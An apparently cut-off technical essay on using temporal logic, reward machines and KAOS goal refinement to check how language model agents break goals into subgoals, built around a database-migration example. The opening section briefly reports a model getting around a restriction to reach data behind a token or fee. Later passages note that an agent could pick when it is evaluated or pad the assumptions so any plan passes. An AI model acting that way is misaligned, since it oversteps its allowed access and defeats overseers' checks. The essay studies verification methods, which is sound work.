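# Formal task specifications as a check on how language models break down human goals

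## Goals, subgoals and formal specifications

A language model agent is a program in which a language model picks an action, such as running a command or filling in a web form, receives the result, and picks the next action. People usually give such an agent a goal without the steps, so the agent splits the goal into subgoals and puts them in order. This ordered list is the agent's decomposition of the goal, and it can differ from what the person meant even if the agent carries out every item. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which its model Claude got around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee. Anthropic says these cases had minimal real-world impact.

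One response is to write the goal in a language that a program can check. A formal specification is a formula, or an automaton (an abstract machine with finitely many states), that classifies every possible course of events as acceptable or unacceptable. The two most relevant languages here, temporal logic and reward machines, are both older than language model agents. Temporal logic entered computer science as a way to specify concurrent programs, and reward machines come from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that trains agents by rewarding them.

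As a running example, suppose an administrator tells an agent to move a database to a new server. An obvious way to break this goal down is to copy the data, check the copy, and delete the original. Many other lists of subgoals would also count as "moving the database", and following some of them would lose the data partway through.

### Propositions and traces

A specification talks about the world through propositions, basic statements that are true or false at each step. The database example needs three:

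- *o*: an intact copy of the database is on the old server.
- *n*: an intact copy is on the new server.
- *k*: a check of the copy is under way.

A trace records one run as a sequence of steps. Each step is the set of propositions true at that point, and any proposition missing from the set is false. In the lecture notes *Runtime Verification*, Bollig (2026) treats these sets as letters and the trace as a word. A careful migration might leave the trace {o}, {o, n}, {o, n, k}, {n}. The data starts on the old server (o), a copy appears on the new one (n), the agent checks the copy (k), and the original is removed.

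A trace throws away almost everything. The commands the agent typed are gone, and so is the hour at which it typed them. Steps have an order but no duration, so a copy that took a week looks the same as one that took a minute. (Timed versions of the logic put a timestamp on every letter, at some cost in difficulty.)

### Linear temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL), which the computer scientist Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977, adds a few operators about time to the ordinary "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "not" (¬). Four of them are enough for nearly all purposes. In the table, φ and ψ stand for any formulas.

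| Formula | Name | Holds at a step when | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| X φ | next | there is a next step and φ holds at it | X n: at the next step the new server has an intact copy |
| F φ | eventually | φ holds now or at some later step | F k: at some point a check is under way |
| G φ | always | φ holds now and at every later step | G o: the old server never loses its copy |
| φ U ψ | until | ψ holds now or later, and φ holds at every step before that | o U n: the old copy survives until the new one exists |

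A trace satisfies a formula when the formula holds at the trace's first step. F φ abbreviates "true U φ", and G φ abbreviates "¬F¬φ", which means that φ never fails.

Until is easy to misread in two ways. First, *o* U *n* requires *n* to become true eventually, so it is false on a trace where the new copy never arrives, even if the old one stays in place throughout. Second, *o* need not hold at the step where *n* first becomes true, so the old copy may disappear at the moment the new one appears.

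Pnueli's logic is defined over infinite traces, which suit an operating system that runs indefinitely but not a migration that ends. De Giacomo and Vardi (2013), in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, studied LTLf, a variant that keeps the same syntax but interprets it over finite traces. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey of 38 studies, use this finite-trace interpretation to evaluate agents' plans, since a plan is a finite list of actions.

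The change has some odd consequences. X φ is false at the last step for any φ, because there is no next step. (LTLf also has a "weak next", which is always true at the last step.) The strict version is useful because it makes the formula ¬X true, "there is no next step", true only at the last step. De Giacomo and Vardi abbreviate this formula as *Last*, and *end* in the database example is the same formula. On an infinite trace it would be false everywhere.

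### The goal of the database example

With *end* available, the administrator's goal becomes

G(o ∨ n) ∧ F(end ∧ n ∧ ¬o)

At every step, at least one of the two servers has an intact copy, and at the last step the new server has one and the old server has none.

The formula needs *end* so that the condition has to hold at the last step. Suppose it required only F(n ∧ ¬o), and a nightly backup job restored the old copy after the agent had deleted it, giving the trace {o}, {o, n}, {n}, {o, n}. F(n ∧ ¬o) is true of this trace because the move was complete at the third step, even though the run finished with the database on both machines. There are other ways to write the condition on the last step. De Giacomo and Vardi point out that over finite traces both GF φ ("at every step, φ is still to come or holds now") and FG φ ("from some step on, φ always holds") mean that φ holds at the last step,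 though over infinite traces they mean quite different things.

The formula does not contain *k*, because checking the copy is only a means to the goal. A run that skips the check still satisfies the formula if the copy happens to be good. The condition ¬o means only that no *intact* copy is on the old server, so a half-deleted database that still holds many customer records would satisfy it.

### From a formula to an automaton

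A program could test a trace by working through the definitions above, but the usual method is to compile the formula into a deterministic finite automaton (DFA). A DFA has a finite set of states, including a start state and some accepting states, and a transition function that gives the next state from the current state and letter. It reads the trace one letter at a time. *When Automata Meet Streams* (2026), a paper on robot planning, states that the trace satisfies the formula if and only if the automaton ends in an accepting state.

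For the database goal three states are enough. Call them *working* (the start), *moved* (the only accepting state) and *lost*.

| True at this step | Next state, from *working* or *moved* | Next state, from *lost* |
|---|---|---|
| *o*, with or without *n* | *working* | *lost* |
| *n* but not *o* | *moved* | *lost* |
| neither | *lost* | *lost* |

The careful migration {o}, {o, n}, {o, n, k}, {n} takes the automaton through *working*, *working*, *working* and *moved*, and it accepts. If the agent instead uses a command that deletes the original before the new copy is complete, the trace is {o}, {}, {n}. Both traces end in {n}, but in the second the automaton enters *lost* at the second step and cannot leave, so it rejects. The table omits the proposition *end* because the end of the trace serves the same purpose.

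Tools such as LTLf2DFA build these tables automatically. *Lecture 2* of Alechina and Logan's course on reward machines describes the usual way to turn a formula into a DFA, which is to build a nondeterministic automaton, one that may have several possible moves on the same letter, and then convert it into a deterministic one. In the worst case, the size of the result is doubly exponential in the length of the formula, and a bound of the form 2^(2^m) already exceeds four billion at m = 5. Short goals like this one stay far below the worst case, but long conjunctions of requirements can approach it.

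Formulas can also be evaluated without the table. *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (Bacchiani, 2026) uses progression, in which a program rewrites the formula after each step into what the rest of the trace must still satisfy. After {o} the database goal is unchanged, and after {} it becomes "false".

Infinite traces are harder to handle than finite ones. LTL formulas compile to Büchi automata (*NeuroSTAR*, 2026), which accept a run if it visits an accepting state infinitely often. *Infinite Trace Objectives with Finite Trace Techniques* (2026) translates LTL into a logic called LTLf+, for which reasoning mostly uses ordinary DFAs. Once the LTL formula is in a normal form, the translation takes time proportional to the formula's length. An agent that maintains a database indefinitely could therefore use many of the same tools as one that moves it once.

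### Reward machines and the labelling function

A reward machine is an automaton of the same kind with payments on its transitions. Parac and Ardon (2026), in *RM-VLM*, define it as a tuple ⟨U, P, δᵤ, δᵣ, u₀, u_A, u_R⟩, in which

- U is a finite set of states and P a finite set of propositions;
- δᵤ : U × 2^P → U is the transition function, where 2^P is the set of all subsets of P, that is, every letter a trace could contain;
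- δᵣ : U × U → ℝ is the reward function, a number for each move from one state to another;
- u₀ is the start state, and u_A and u_R are optional accepting and rejecting states, at which the episode ends.

The idea first appeared in a slightly more general form in *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020), where each state gives the agent a whole reward function for the next step. The version that gives plain numbers is a special case. In the paper's example, a robot must fetch coffee and bring it to an office without stepping on the decorations. The machine stays in state u₀ until the robot has coffee, then moves to u₁. Entering the office gives a reward of 1 and ends the task if the machine is in u₁, but gives no reward in u₀. Breaking a decoration in either state ends the episode with no reward. The reward for the same movement therefore depends on what the robot has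 already done. Ordinary reinforcement learning assumes that reward depends only on the present step, and the machine's state supplies the missing history in a form that a learner can use.

Alechina and Logan's method turns any DFA into a reward machine by giving a reward of 0 for ordinary transitions, a reward such as 1 for reaching an accepting end state, and minus infinity for reaching a rejecting one. The database goal needs a small adjustment first. A machine that runs alongside the agent cannot detect that a step is the last one, so *end* must be added as a proposition. The machine then stays in u₀ as long as (o ∨ n) ∧ ¬end holds. It moves to u_A with a reward of 1 on end ∧ n ∧ ¬o, and moves to u_R on anything else. Somebody must still decide what makes *end* true. It could be a time limit or the agent's own announcement that it has finished, but the second option lets the agent choose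 when it is evaluated.

What a formula requires in practice depends on the labelling function, the procedure that decides which propositions are true in an observed situation. Parac and Ardon define it as a map L : S → 2^P from states of the environment to sets of propositions. Toro Icarte and colleagues define it over the state before an action, the action, and the state after. This suits a proposition like *k*, since whether a check is under way depends on what the agent is doing as well as on what the disks contain. In both versions, a formula can refer to the environment only through labels, as Bacchiani stresses. If the labelling function sets *n* to true whenever a file with the right name exists on the new server, G(o ∨ n) can hold even if the records in that file are wrong. The formula would be written the same way if the labelling function compared every record. Parac and Ardon report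 that labelling functions are usually engineered by hand for each environment, often with access to internal state that a real setting would not provide.

### Safety and liveness

The two halves of the database goal are different in kind, and the difference decides what anyone can know partway through a run.

G(o ∨ n) is a safety property, which means it requires that something bad never happens. Bollig defines a safety property as one where every trace that violates the formula has a finite prefix after which no continuation can satisfy it. The prefix {o}, {} is an example, because the formula stays false even if an engineer restores the data from tape an hour later. In the automaton, this prefix leads to *lost*, a state with no exit. The monitors in *PrefixGuard* (2026), a system that warns of failures in language model agents, also have an absorbing state, called "bad", which they enter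 exactly when no continuation can repair the run.

A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) defines it formally as a property that any finite trace can be extended to satisfy. However long the copying takes, F n may still come true, so waiting can't refute it. Alpern and Schneider introduced this definition in *Defining Liveness* (1985) and also proved that every property of traces is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, which is how the database goal is already divided.

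De Giacomo and Vardi remark that the word "liveness" fits less well on finite traces, since an eventuality fails if it has not come true by the time the trace stops. A monitor can confirm F n early, because F n stays true once the copy exists. It cannot give a verdict on F(end ∧ n ∧ ¬o) until the last step, because a later step can always undo n ∧ ¬o. Over finite traces this formula is equivalent to GF(n ∧ ¬o), which can be decided here only because the migration ends. Bollig lists formulas of the form GF p among those that no monitor can ever settle, as either true or false, on an infinite trace.

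Neither half of the specification is much use alone. A specification made only of prohibitions tends to allow inaction. An agent that does nothing produces {o}, {o}, {o}, which satisfies G(o ∨ n). A specification made only of end results doesn't constrain how the agent reaches them, so the agent that destroyed the only copy before rebuilding it still satisfied F(end ∧ n ∧ ¬o).

### Where a specification can act

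The same formula can be applied to the plan, used in the training reward, or checked during the run. Any error in translating the administrator's words into the formula affects all three uses.

A checker can examine an agent's proposed plan before the agent acts. Dantas and colleagues define a plan as a finite sequence of actions from the agent's set of tools, and say it satisfies a formula when the trace it would produce does. Someone must therefore supply a model of what each action does, for instance that deleting the original makes *o* false. A model checker can then search every run the model allows for one that violates the formula. The verdict is only as good as the model. Bollig warns that an abstract model may include executions that cannot occur in reality, which makes a verdict reached purely in advance misleading. A checker can also examine the subgoals alone, testing whether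 they are together sufficient for the goal, given some stated facts about the world.

In training, the formula is used to generate reward, typically through an automaton or a reward machine, and so shapes the agent's habits. This need not involve a particular request from an administrator. Bacchiani distinguishes three uses of a formula. It can give a single reward at the end of an episode, give a continuous signal that measures how close the automaton is to acceptance, or only score the finished agent, without affecting its reward.

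A monitor checks the trace during the run, using only the labels seen so far and no model of the environment. It can detect the step at which {o} becomes {}, but by then the data is gone. To prevent the loss, a monitor has to intercept the delete command and block it while *n* is false. Blocking the command can keep G(o ∨ n) true, but it cannot bring about F(end ∧ n ∧ ¬o), because the agent still has to make the copy.

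## What it means for subgoals to add up to the goal

Requirements engineering is the work of determining what a software system must achieve before anyone builds it. Engineers split broad goals into narrower ones until each can be assigned to a single person, device or program. A split can look sensible but leave something out, and the requirements method KAOS ("Keep All Objectives Satisfied") has a formal test for such omissions. In *Formal Refinement Patterns for Goal-Driven Requirements Elaboration*, Darimont and van Lamsweerde (1996) compiled a catalogue of common splits and proved each one correct, so that engineers could reuse the proofs.

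*Engineering Requirements for System Reliability and Security*, van Lamsweerde's overview of KAOS, defines a correct split of a goal into subgoals by three conditions. Here Φ is the goal, S₁ to Sₘ are the subgoals, and D stands for facts about the world in which the system runs.

- Completeness: S₁ ∧ … ∧ Sₘ ∧ D implies Φ. Every trace that satisfies the subgoals and the facts also satisfies the goal.
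- Consistency: at least one trace satisfies S₁ ∧ … ∧ Sₘ ∧ D.
- Minimality: if you drop any one subgoal, the others and D no longer imply Φ.

Completeness, which requires the subgoals together to imply the goal, is the refinement test itself. Consistency is needed because contradictory subgoals imply everything and would pass that test trivially. An agent that promised both G o (never lose the old copy) and F ¬o (remove the old copy) would have a "complete" decomposition of any goal. Minimality excludes unnecessary subgoals and is the most debatable of the three conditions.

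### AND, OR and milestone refinements

The agent must achieve every subgoal in an AND refinement but only one in an OR refinement. *The SysML/KAOS Domain Modeling Approach* (Tueno, Laleau and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a driverless vehicle that has to locate itself. The vehicle must capture raw positions, validate them against a sensor and compute an accurate position, but it can capture the raw positions by either GPS or Wi-Fi. A milestone refinement is an AND refinement whose subgoals come in a set order, which is how most people would read "copy, check, delete".

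Tueno Fotso, Frappier and colleagues (2018), in *SysML/KAOS Domain Models and B System Specifications*, list what someone must prove in each case. Every goal has a guard, the condition under which work on it may start, and a postcondition, which is true once the work is done. For a parent goal P with subgoals A and B:

| Refinement | Starting | Finishing | Further condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | guard(A) → guard(P), guard(B) → guard(P) | post(A) ∧ post(B) → post(P) | none |
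| OR | guard(A) → guard(P), guard(B) → guard(P) | post(A) → post(P), post(B) → post(P) | post(A) → ¬guard(B), post(B) → ¬guard(A) |
| Milestone | guard(A) → guard(P) | post(B) → post(P) | G(post(A) → F guard(B)) |

The further condition for OR means that once one alternative has succeeded, the other can't start.

The AND row combines the two postconditions as if they held at the same moment. Let A be "copy the data", with postcondition *n*, and B be "remove the original", with postcondition ¬*o*. Together they give *n* ∧ ¬*o*, exactly the state the administrator wants at the end, so the row is satisfied. But nothing in it guarantees that *n* is still true when ¬*o* becomes true. The milestone row is stricter here, since the last subgoal's postcondition has to imply the parent's by itself, and ¬*o* alone does not imply *n* ∧ ¬*o*. (These proofs come on top of the method's usual ones, which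 include a proof that every step preserves the stated invariants. *o* ∨ *n* would belong there.)

### A list that loses the data

The obvious decomposition of the database goal, written as formulas, is F n, F k and F ¬o. These mean that at some point a copy exists on the new server, at some point a check is under way, and at some point the old copy is gone. The following run achieves all three.

| Step | True | What happens | Subgoal achieved |
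|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | {o} | the data is on the old server | |
| 2 | {o, n} | the agent copies it to a temporary folder on the new one | F n |
| 3 | {o, n, k} | the agent checks the copy | F k |
| 4 | {o} | a cleanup job empties the temporary folder | |
| 5 | {} | the agent deletes the original | F ¬o |

The database no longer exists, and both halves of Φ = G(o ∨ n) ∧ F(end ∧ n ∧ ¬o) are false. The order of the steps isn't the problem. An administrator could write the order into the list as F(n ∧ F(k ∧ F ¬o)), and this run would satisfy that too. A run like this, which achieves each subgoal in its turn and misses the goal, is a staged loophole. (There are other ways to get one, which come later.)

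Checks weaker than the refinement test would let the list through. *From Natural Language Intent to Executable Control* (2026), a paper on planning for cyber-physical systems, describes an algorithm that finds contradictions between a language model's task plan and a temporal-logic specification before the system computes any control commands. This list doesn't contradict Φ, because the careful migration described earlier satisfies both. The solver in *Reward Shaping and Action Masking for Compositional Tasks using Behavior Trees* (2026) verifies the converse of completeness, that whenever the task is complete, the subtask was completed along the way. It also looks for runs in which the subtask never happens, to rule out formulas that are trivially true. F n and F ¬o would both pass, since no run can satisfy Φ without them, even though the two together don't guarantee Φ.

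To test completeness, a solver searches for a trace that satisfies S₁ ∧ … ∧ Sₘ ∧ D ∧ ¬Φ. If it finds one, the decomposition is incomplete, and the trace often suggests what is missing. In van Lamsweerde's example, the goal is that a train on one block of track eventually reaches the next block. The two subgoals are that the signal eventually turns to "go" and that a train on the block while the signal is at "go" eventually moves on. The tool FAUST found a run in which the train goes back to the previous block, so the signal can turn to "go" when no train is there. The missing subgoal is that the train waits on its block until it moves to the next one. The database list has much the same gap, since *n* and ¬*o* each come true but never at the same time.

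FAUST searches only for traces up to a maximum length set by the user, so it can show that a decomposition has a fault but can't show that it has none. In the database list, if every run starts in {o}, a search limited to two steps finds nothing wrong, because the only two-step trace that satisfies all three subgoals is {o}, {n, k}, and it satisfies Φ. With three steps, the search can find the counterexample {o}, {o, n, k}, {}. For formulas this small, a program can avoid the limit by compiling the whole conjunction into an automaton and looking for a reachable accepting state, which covers traces of every length. KAOS goals in general range over objects such as trains and blocks, and Nguyen, Sebastiani and colleagues (2016), in *Multi-Objective Reasoning with Constrained Goal Models*, point out that reasoning in full KAOS is undecidable. Their goal models use plain propositions and linear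 arithmetic and scale to thousands of elements, but they have no temporal operators, so they can't distinguish a copy that existed once from a copy that still exists.

### Repairing the list

Adding one subgoal and one fact is enough to repair the list. The new subgoal is G(o ∨ n), the safety half of Φ. The new fact, added to D, is G(¬o → G ¬o), which means that once the old server has lost its intact copy, it never gets one back. The argument that these additions are enough starts from any finite trace that satisfies the four subgoals and the new fact.

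1. By F ¬o, there is a step at which *o* is false.
2. By the fact, *o* stays false from that step on, so it is false at the last step.
3. By G(o ∨ n), either *o* or *n* is true at the last step. Since *o* is false there, *n* is true.
4. The last step therefore satisfies end ∧ n ∧ ¬o, which gives F(end ∧ n ∧ ¬o).
5. The other half of Φ is G(o ∨ n), which is already on the list.

So the implication holds. The argument works only if the trace has a last step, so it would fail for a migration that never ended. The list is also consistent, since the careful migration satisfies every item on it.

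It is legitimate to copy half of the goal, G(o ∨ n), into the list of subgoals. The formula constrains every step of the run, including the steps between the agent's actions, and a subgoal like "copy the data" can't replace any part of it. A decomposition that lists only things to achieve will usually miss conditions of this kind.

### Why a person would keep the check

The proof never used F n or F k, so the minimal set omits both and keeps only F ¬o and G(o ∨ n). Dropping F n is harmless because the proof shows that *n* holds at the end anyway. Without F k, the agent need not check the copy before it deletes the original. This is logically correct, since *n* already means that the copy is intact.

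A person would keep the check because nobody can see *n*. The agent sees file sizes, checksums and error messages. If it deletes the original without checking them, G(o ∨ n) stays true only by luck. KAOS similarly requires that whoever is responsible for a subgoal be able to meet it with what they can observe and control. When the subgoal mentions something they can't observe, one pattern van Lamsweerde describes introduces an observable stand-in and adds a subgoal that the stand-in be accurate.

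For the database, let *c* mean "a check has just reported that the new copy is intact". The agent can observe *c*. Replace the list with two subgoals, o U c (keep the old copy until a check succeeds) and F ¬o. Then put three facts in D:

- G(c → n): when a check reports an intact copy, the copy is intact.
- G(n → G n): an intact copy on the new server stays intact.
- G(¬o → G ¬o), as before.

The old copy survives until *c*, when *n* is true, and *n* stays true from then on, so G(o ∨ n) holds. The old copy eventually goes and doesn't return, so at the last step *n* is true and *o* is false. This list is complete and minimal, and it now needs the check. The agent can also follow this list, while it wasn't obvious that it could follow G(o ∨ n).

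### The weight that facts carry

With the new version, the decomposition would pass the refinement test and the administrator would still lose the database. In the run that lost the data, the cleanup job deleted a copy that the agent had already checked. If the check reported success at step 3, that run satisfies both o U c and F ¬o. Only the supposed fact G(n → G n) rules it out, and that is false on a server with a cleanup job.

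The formula G(¬o → G ¬o) is no safer. A run in which the nightly backup job restores the old copy violates this formula and does not satisfy Φ, even though every subgoal on the repaired list holds. The solver could have found this run too if D had been empty.

Van Lamsweerde separates two kinds of statement that are both part of D here. A domain property describes how the world is, such as that a train is moving if and only if its speed is not zero. An expectation is a goal for somebody or something outside the software, such as that passengers leave the train when the doors open at their destination, and the software can't enforce it. Both persistence facts in the database example are expectations about other programs, and an administrator who saw them labeled that way would probably check the cleanup and backup schedules. Nguyen and colleagues draw assumptions as boxes in the goal diagram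 for a similar reason. In their model of a meeting scheduler, "participants use the system calendar" is one such box, and it has to hold for a particular refinement to work.

A related difficulty is specifying what doesn't change. In KAOS, as in temporal logic generally, a specification permits any transition it does not forbid. A reader of "copy, check, delete" assumes that the copy remains in place between steps, but a solver can make it disappear. This is the frame problem, and KAOS handles part of it with a built-in rule that an operation changes only the variables its description lists as outputs. Someone has to write that list for every operation, and an agent with a command line has a great many. Other programs running alongside the agent can also make changes.

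Facts can also be too strong because the logic cannot express the weaker truth. Winikoff (2019), in *Towards Deriving Verification Properties*, gives the rule G(remind(X) → do(X)) for a robot that cares for an elderly person, which means that a reminder always works. He says that this is too strong and that a better version would need probabilities. "Remind the person to take the medication" is a complete decomposition of "the person takes the medication" if D includes this rule, but not otherwise.

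It matters, then, who writes D. In *Event-B Agent* (2026), a language model plans how to develop a formal model from natural-language requirements in successive steps, and also proposes the "gluing invariants" that connect each detailed version to the more abstract one. One simple invariant of this kind, from Tueno Fotso and colleagues, is that an aircraft's landing gear counts as retracted if any one of its landing sets is retracted. A model checker and a theorem prover then check the language model's output. They can establish that the statements fit together logically, but not that landing gear works that way. In the extreme case, a planner that may add anything to D could add "if all my subgoals hold, then Φ holds", and any consistent list of subgoals would pass.

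### Language-model plans as refinement graphs

Sharfuddin and Breaux (2024), in *Language models are robotic planners*, applied the KAOS view of goals to plans that language models write. Their tasks came from VirtualHome, a simulated household in which a virtual person carries out instructions such as "open the bathroom window". They asked three OpenAI models to write each plan as a refinement graph in C++. The prompt contained definitions for goals and refinements, the actions available to the virtual person, a subgoal for each action, and one worked example (turning off a floor lamp). The prompt ended partway through a line of code that declared the new goal, and the model filled in the rest. A short program then extracted the steps from the graph.

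Sharfuddin and Breaux compared each model-written plan with a human-written one. They counted the most steps the two plans share in the same order (their longest common subsequence) and divided by the length of the longer plan. Over 20 tasks, GPT-4 scored 94.17%, GPT-4 Turbo 93.66% and GPT-3.5 Turbo 89.44%. GPT-4 Turbo matched a human plan exactly in 15 cases. Earlier work scored between 31% and 34%, but on the full set of 201 tasks. Sharfuddin and Breaux picked their 20 by hand and warn against a direct comparison.

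The scores measure resemblance to what people wrote, so they can penalize a sufficient plan or reward an insufficient one. All three models lost marks for including the harmless step "find light" before switching off the bedroom light. Every human plan for "open door" in the dataset consisted of the single step "walk to home office", which does not open a door. Sharfuddin and Breaux excluded such tasks, but if they had kept them, a model that reproduced the mistake would have scored well.

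More important for the refinement test, each graph carries a label that declares the refinement complete. The worked example has this label, and the model copied it in the output that the paper prints. No solver tested the label, and none could have, because the goals were only names, such as "TurnedOnFloorLampInHomeOffice", without formulas to define them. The graphs also contained only goals to achieve. Sharfuddin and Breaux didn't need goals to maintain or avoid a condition because the simulator handled things like obstacles, but the goal that repaired the list in the database example was a goal to maintain.

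A follow-up study, *Generative Goal Modeling* (Sharfuddin and Breaux, 2025), used GPT-4o to extract goals from interviews about software and to link broad goals to narrower ones. The model's judgements matched human labels for 72.2% of 550 pairs of goals. On a first batch of 50 pairs, the two researchers barely agreed on the labels (a kappa of 0.288, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and they reached 0.711 only after writing down four rules. One rule counts a goal as a refinement if it is a step in the process that the broader goal describes. This rule applies to one link at a time, so "check the copy" and "delete the original" would each pass even if the whole list of subgoals were not enough to achieve the broader goal.

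All of these models are old by now, and newer ones would very likely score higher, but the same measures still wouldn't test completeness. Asking the model to check its own subtasks doesn't test it either. In *CAPER* (2026), a system for robotic laboratory experiments, the language model reviews its subtasks in natural language for contradictions, redundancies and omissions, and revises them until they look coherent. This can catch an experiment that measures a sample before making it. But the model reviews the plan with the same assumptions it used to write it, so if it left out a cleanup job, it may miss the omission on review.

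### What the decomposition adds once the goal is formal

The refinement test requires Φ to be a formula, and for many goals nobody can write one. Winikoff starts from aims such as "do no harm", which he thinks no one can formalise effectively, and has a person refine them until the pieces are specific enough for temporal logic. At each stage the person asks an informal version of the completeness question. For example, Winikoff asks whether enough food, enough drink and the correct medication are sufficient for good health, and answers that they probably aren't, because health also takes exercise and company. This informal question is useful to the person refining the goal, but no program can answer it.

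When someone can write Φ, an obvious objection is that writing it was the difficult part, so the language model's list of subgoals seems to add little. The administrator must state the goal exactly before anyone can test the decomposition, and a planner with a description of what each action does could even compute a plan directly from Φ.

Knowing exactly what you want is different from knowing how to get it, and mathematics is the clearest example. *ProsaBuddy* (2026) uses language model agents to write machine-checked proofs about real-time systems. The goal is a lemma, so it is formal from the start. A primary agent splits a difficult lemma into subgoals and hands them to subagents, and a program checks that the lemma follows from the subgoals. If a subagent fails on subgoal B, the primary agent can split B into C and D and keep whatever the others have already proved. A bad split wastes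 time but can't produce a false theorem. It can do more harm in the database case, because an agent that discovers the problem halfway through may already have deleted something.

Decomposition also assigns responsibilities to components, and some of these can be computed. Damera, Matheu and Baras (2026), in *Contract-Based Agentic Systems Engineering*, consider a system in which every component but one is fixed and a language model has to write the missing one. From the system's goal and the contracts of the fixed components (what each assumes and what it guarantees in return), they compute the weakest requirement on the missing component that ensures the system meets its goal. Their example is a warehouse robot that must reach a dock while staying 0.40 m away from a worker. The perception software locates the worker accurately only if the robot turns slowly, so the computed requirement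 includes a limit on turning. A task description that mentions only the dock and the worker omits this limit. Damera and colleagues prove that such a description allows controllers that break the system, and that no test using idealised stand-ins for the other components can distinguish all of these controllers from sound ones.

The computed subgoal may still be impossible to carry out, because the algebra describes sets of behaviours without accounting for the information available to a component at the time. One requirement in the warehouse limits how fast the robot may have turned during the two seconds before a stop. A controller that followed this literally would have to predict its stops. A controller that always turns slowly satisfies the limit without predicting anything, but a person or a model has to come up with that solution.

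Finally, a mismatch between the list and the formula can reveal a mistake in the formula. KAOS analysts ask "why?" about a low-level goal to find the broader goal it serves. Similarly, an administrator who learns that F k is redundant can ask why the model included a check, and may realise that they wanted evidence of a good copy before the original was removed, which Φ doesn't require.

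## Turning instructions into formulas, and who can tell when the formula is wrong

An administrator who can't write the goal as a formula will probably ask a language model to do it, and the model may make a mistake that neither a solver nor the administrator detects.

### From a sentence to a formula

Suppose the administrator types "keep the old copy until you check the new one". English, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation*, divide the work of translation into steps that many systems follow in some form:

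1. Lifting: find the phrases that state propositions and put placeholders in their place. This leaves "prop1 until prop2".
2. Translation: turn the remaining words into logic, here prop1 U prop2.
3. Grounding: replace each placeholder with a proposition that the environment really has. With *c* again standing for a successful check, the result is *o* U *c*.

The sentence "You have an apple until you eat it" also becomes "prop1 until prop2", so a translator that works on placeholders has to learn the pattern only once.

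Grounding is easy to get wrong. Read literally, "until you check" refers to *k* (a check is under way), but *o* U *k* lets the old copy disappear as soon as the check begins. In one of English and colleagues' datasets, someone tells a warehouse robot to "drop off the long chair to the loading dock". The "long chair" is the bench, so the right proposition is deliver(bench, loading_dock).

Some systems don't let the model write logic at all. Quansah and Bonnah (2026), in *NeuroNL2LTL*, trained a model to write restricted English such as "always, if p, then eventually, q", which a parser converts to G(p → F q). Ma, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification*, have the model build a tree of scopes, relations and propositions, and fixed rules turn the tree into a formula. Any mistake must then be in the restricted English or the tree, both of which are easier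 to read than the formula. (Models can write reward machines from instructions too, with similar risks.)

### What a program can tell about a formula

A program can easily check whether a formula is well-formed, meaning it follows the grammar of the logic. It can also test whether the formula is satisfiable (at least one trace makes it true) and non-trivial (at least one trace makes it false). A formula that fails either test can't be a sensible translation of any instruction.

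None of this shows that the formula means what the person said. *o* U *k* is well-formed, satisfiable and non-trivial, but it's still the wrong formula. To detect the error, a program needs a reference formula to compare it with. Two formulas φ₁ and φ₂ are equivalent if no trace satisfies one without the other, so a solver tests whether φ₁ ∧ ¬φ₂ and ¬φ₁ ∧ φ₂ are both unsatisfiable. Quansah and Bonnah run this test with Spot, a software library that compiles LTL formulas into automata. The trace {o}, {o, n}, {n, k} shows that *o* U *k* and *o* U *c* are not equivalent. In this trace, the old copy disappears at the moment the check starts, which *o* U *k* allows and *o* U *c* does not.

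In Quansah and Bonnah's tests, most of the well-formed formulas were wrong. Their system produced a well-formed formula for 93.7% of requirements, and about 86% of its outputs were also satisfiable and non-trivial, but only 27.8% were equivalent to the reference. They report that 71.6% of the wrong formulas passed all the checks, but the pass rates in the same paper imply a larger share, about four fifths.

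The bigger difficulty is that equivalence testing works only on a benchmark, where the right formula is already known. An administrator who had that formula wouldn't need the translation.

### Six ways to get it wrong

The table shows six errors that recur in the research, rewritten for the database. The row on units uses signal temporal logic (STL), in which propositions can compare a measurement with a number and operators can have a time window. F[0,1800] φ means that φ holds at some point in the next 1,800 time units. The row on "each" and "all" involves two databases, and *d₁* means that the new copy of the first has passed its check. In the last row, *r* means "the agent has removed the original".

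| Error | Instruction | Wrong | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Unless" as plain negation | Keep the old copy unless a check succeeds | G(¬c → o) | (o U c) ∨ G o |
| Reversed implication | The old copy may be missing only if there is a new one | G(n → ¬o) | G(¬o → n) |
| Invented event | Keep the old copy whenever a check is running | G((¬k ∧ X k) → X o) | G(k → o) |
| "Each" for "all" | Keep the old copies until all the new ones pass | (o₁ U d₁) ∧ (o₂ U d₂) | (o₁ ∧ o₂) U (d₁ ∧ d₂) |
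| Wrong unit | Finish within half an hour (clock in seconds) | F[0,30] (n ∧ ¬o) | F[0,1800] (n ∧ ¬o) |
| Invented proposition | Once the old copy is gone, never lose the new one | G(r → G n) | G(¬o → G n) |

**"Unless".** The proposition *c* is true only at the step where a check has just succeeded. One step later it is false again, and G(¬c → o) requires the old copy once more, so the agent can never finish the move. Ma and colleagues found GPT-4o making this kind of error on an aerospace requirement. The navigation software must average the angles from two modules "unless the system switches to single module or GPS signal is restored". GPT-4o wrote the two exceptions as extra conditions, "not single module" and "not GPS", in front of the arrow. The human-written reference uses until instead:

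G(dual → (average U (single ∨ gps)))

This is also stricter than the sentence. A flight that used both modules to the end and never regained GPS would violate the reference, because the "until" would never be fulfilled. The table's version, (o U c) ∨ G o, which logicians call "weak until", avoids the problem by allowing for the case where the exception never occurs.

**Reversed implication.** G(n → ¬o) is true of the run {o}, {}, in which the agent simply destroys the database, because *n* is never true and the arrow therefore demands nothing. It is false of the careful migration, where both copies exist for a while. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, gave six models 15 requirements from real specification documents and collected five formulas per model for each. One requirement permits a manual override except during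 two conditions, EMCON and HERO. A typical answer, from GPT-5 mini, was

G((a ∧ ¬e ∧ ¬h) → X p)

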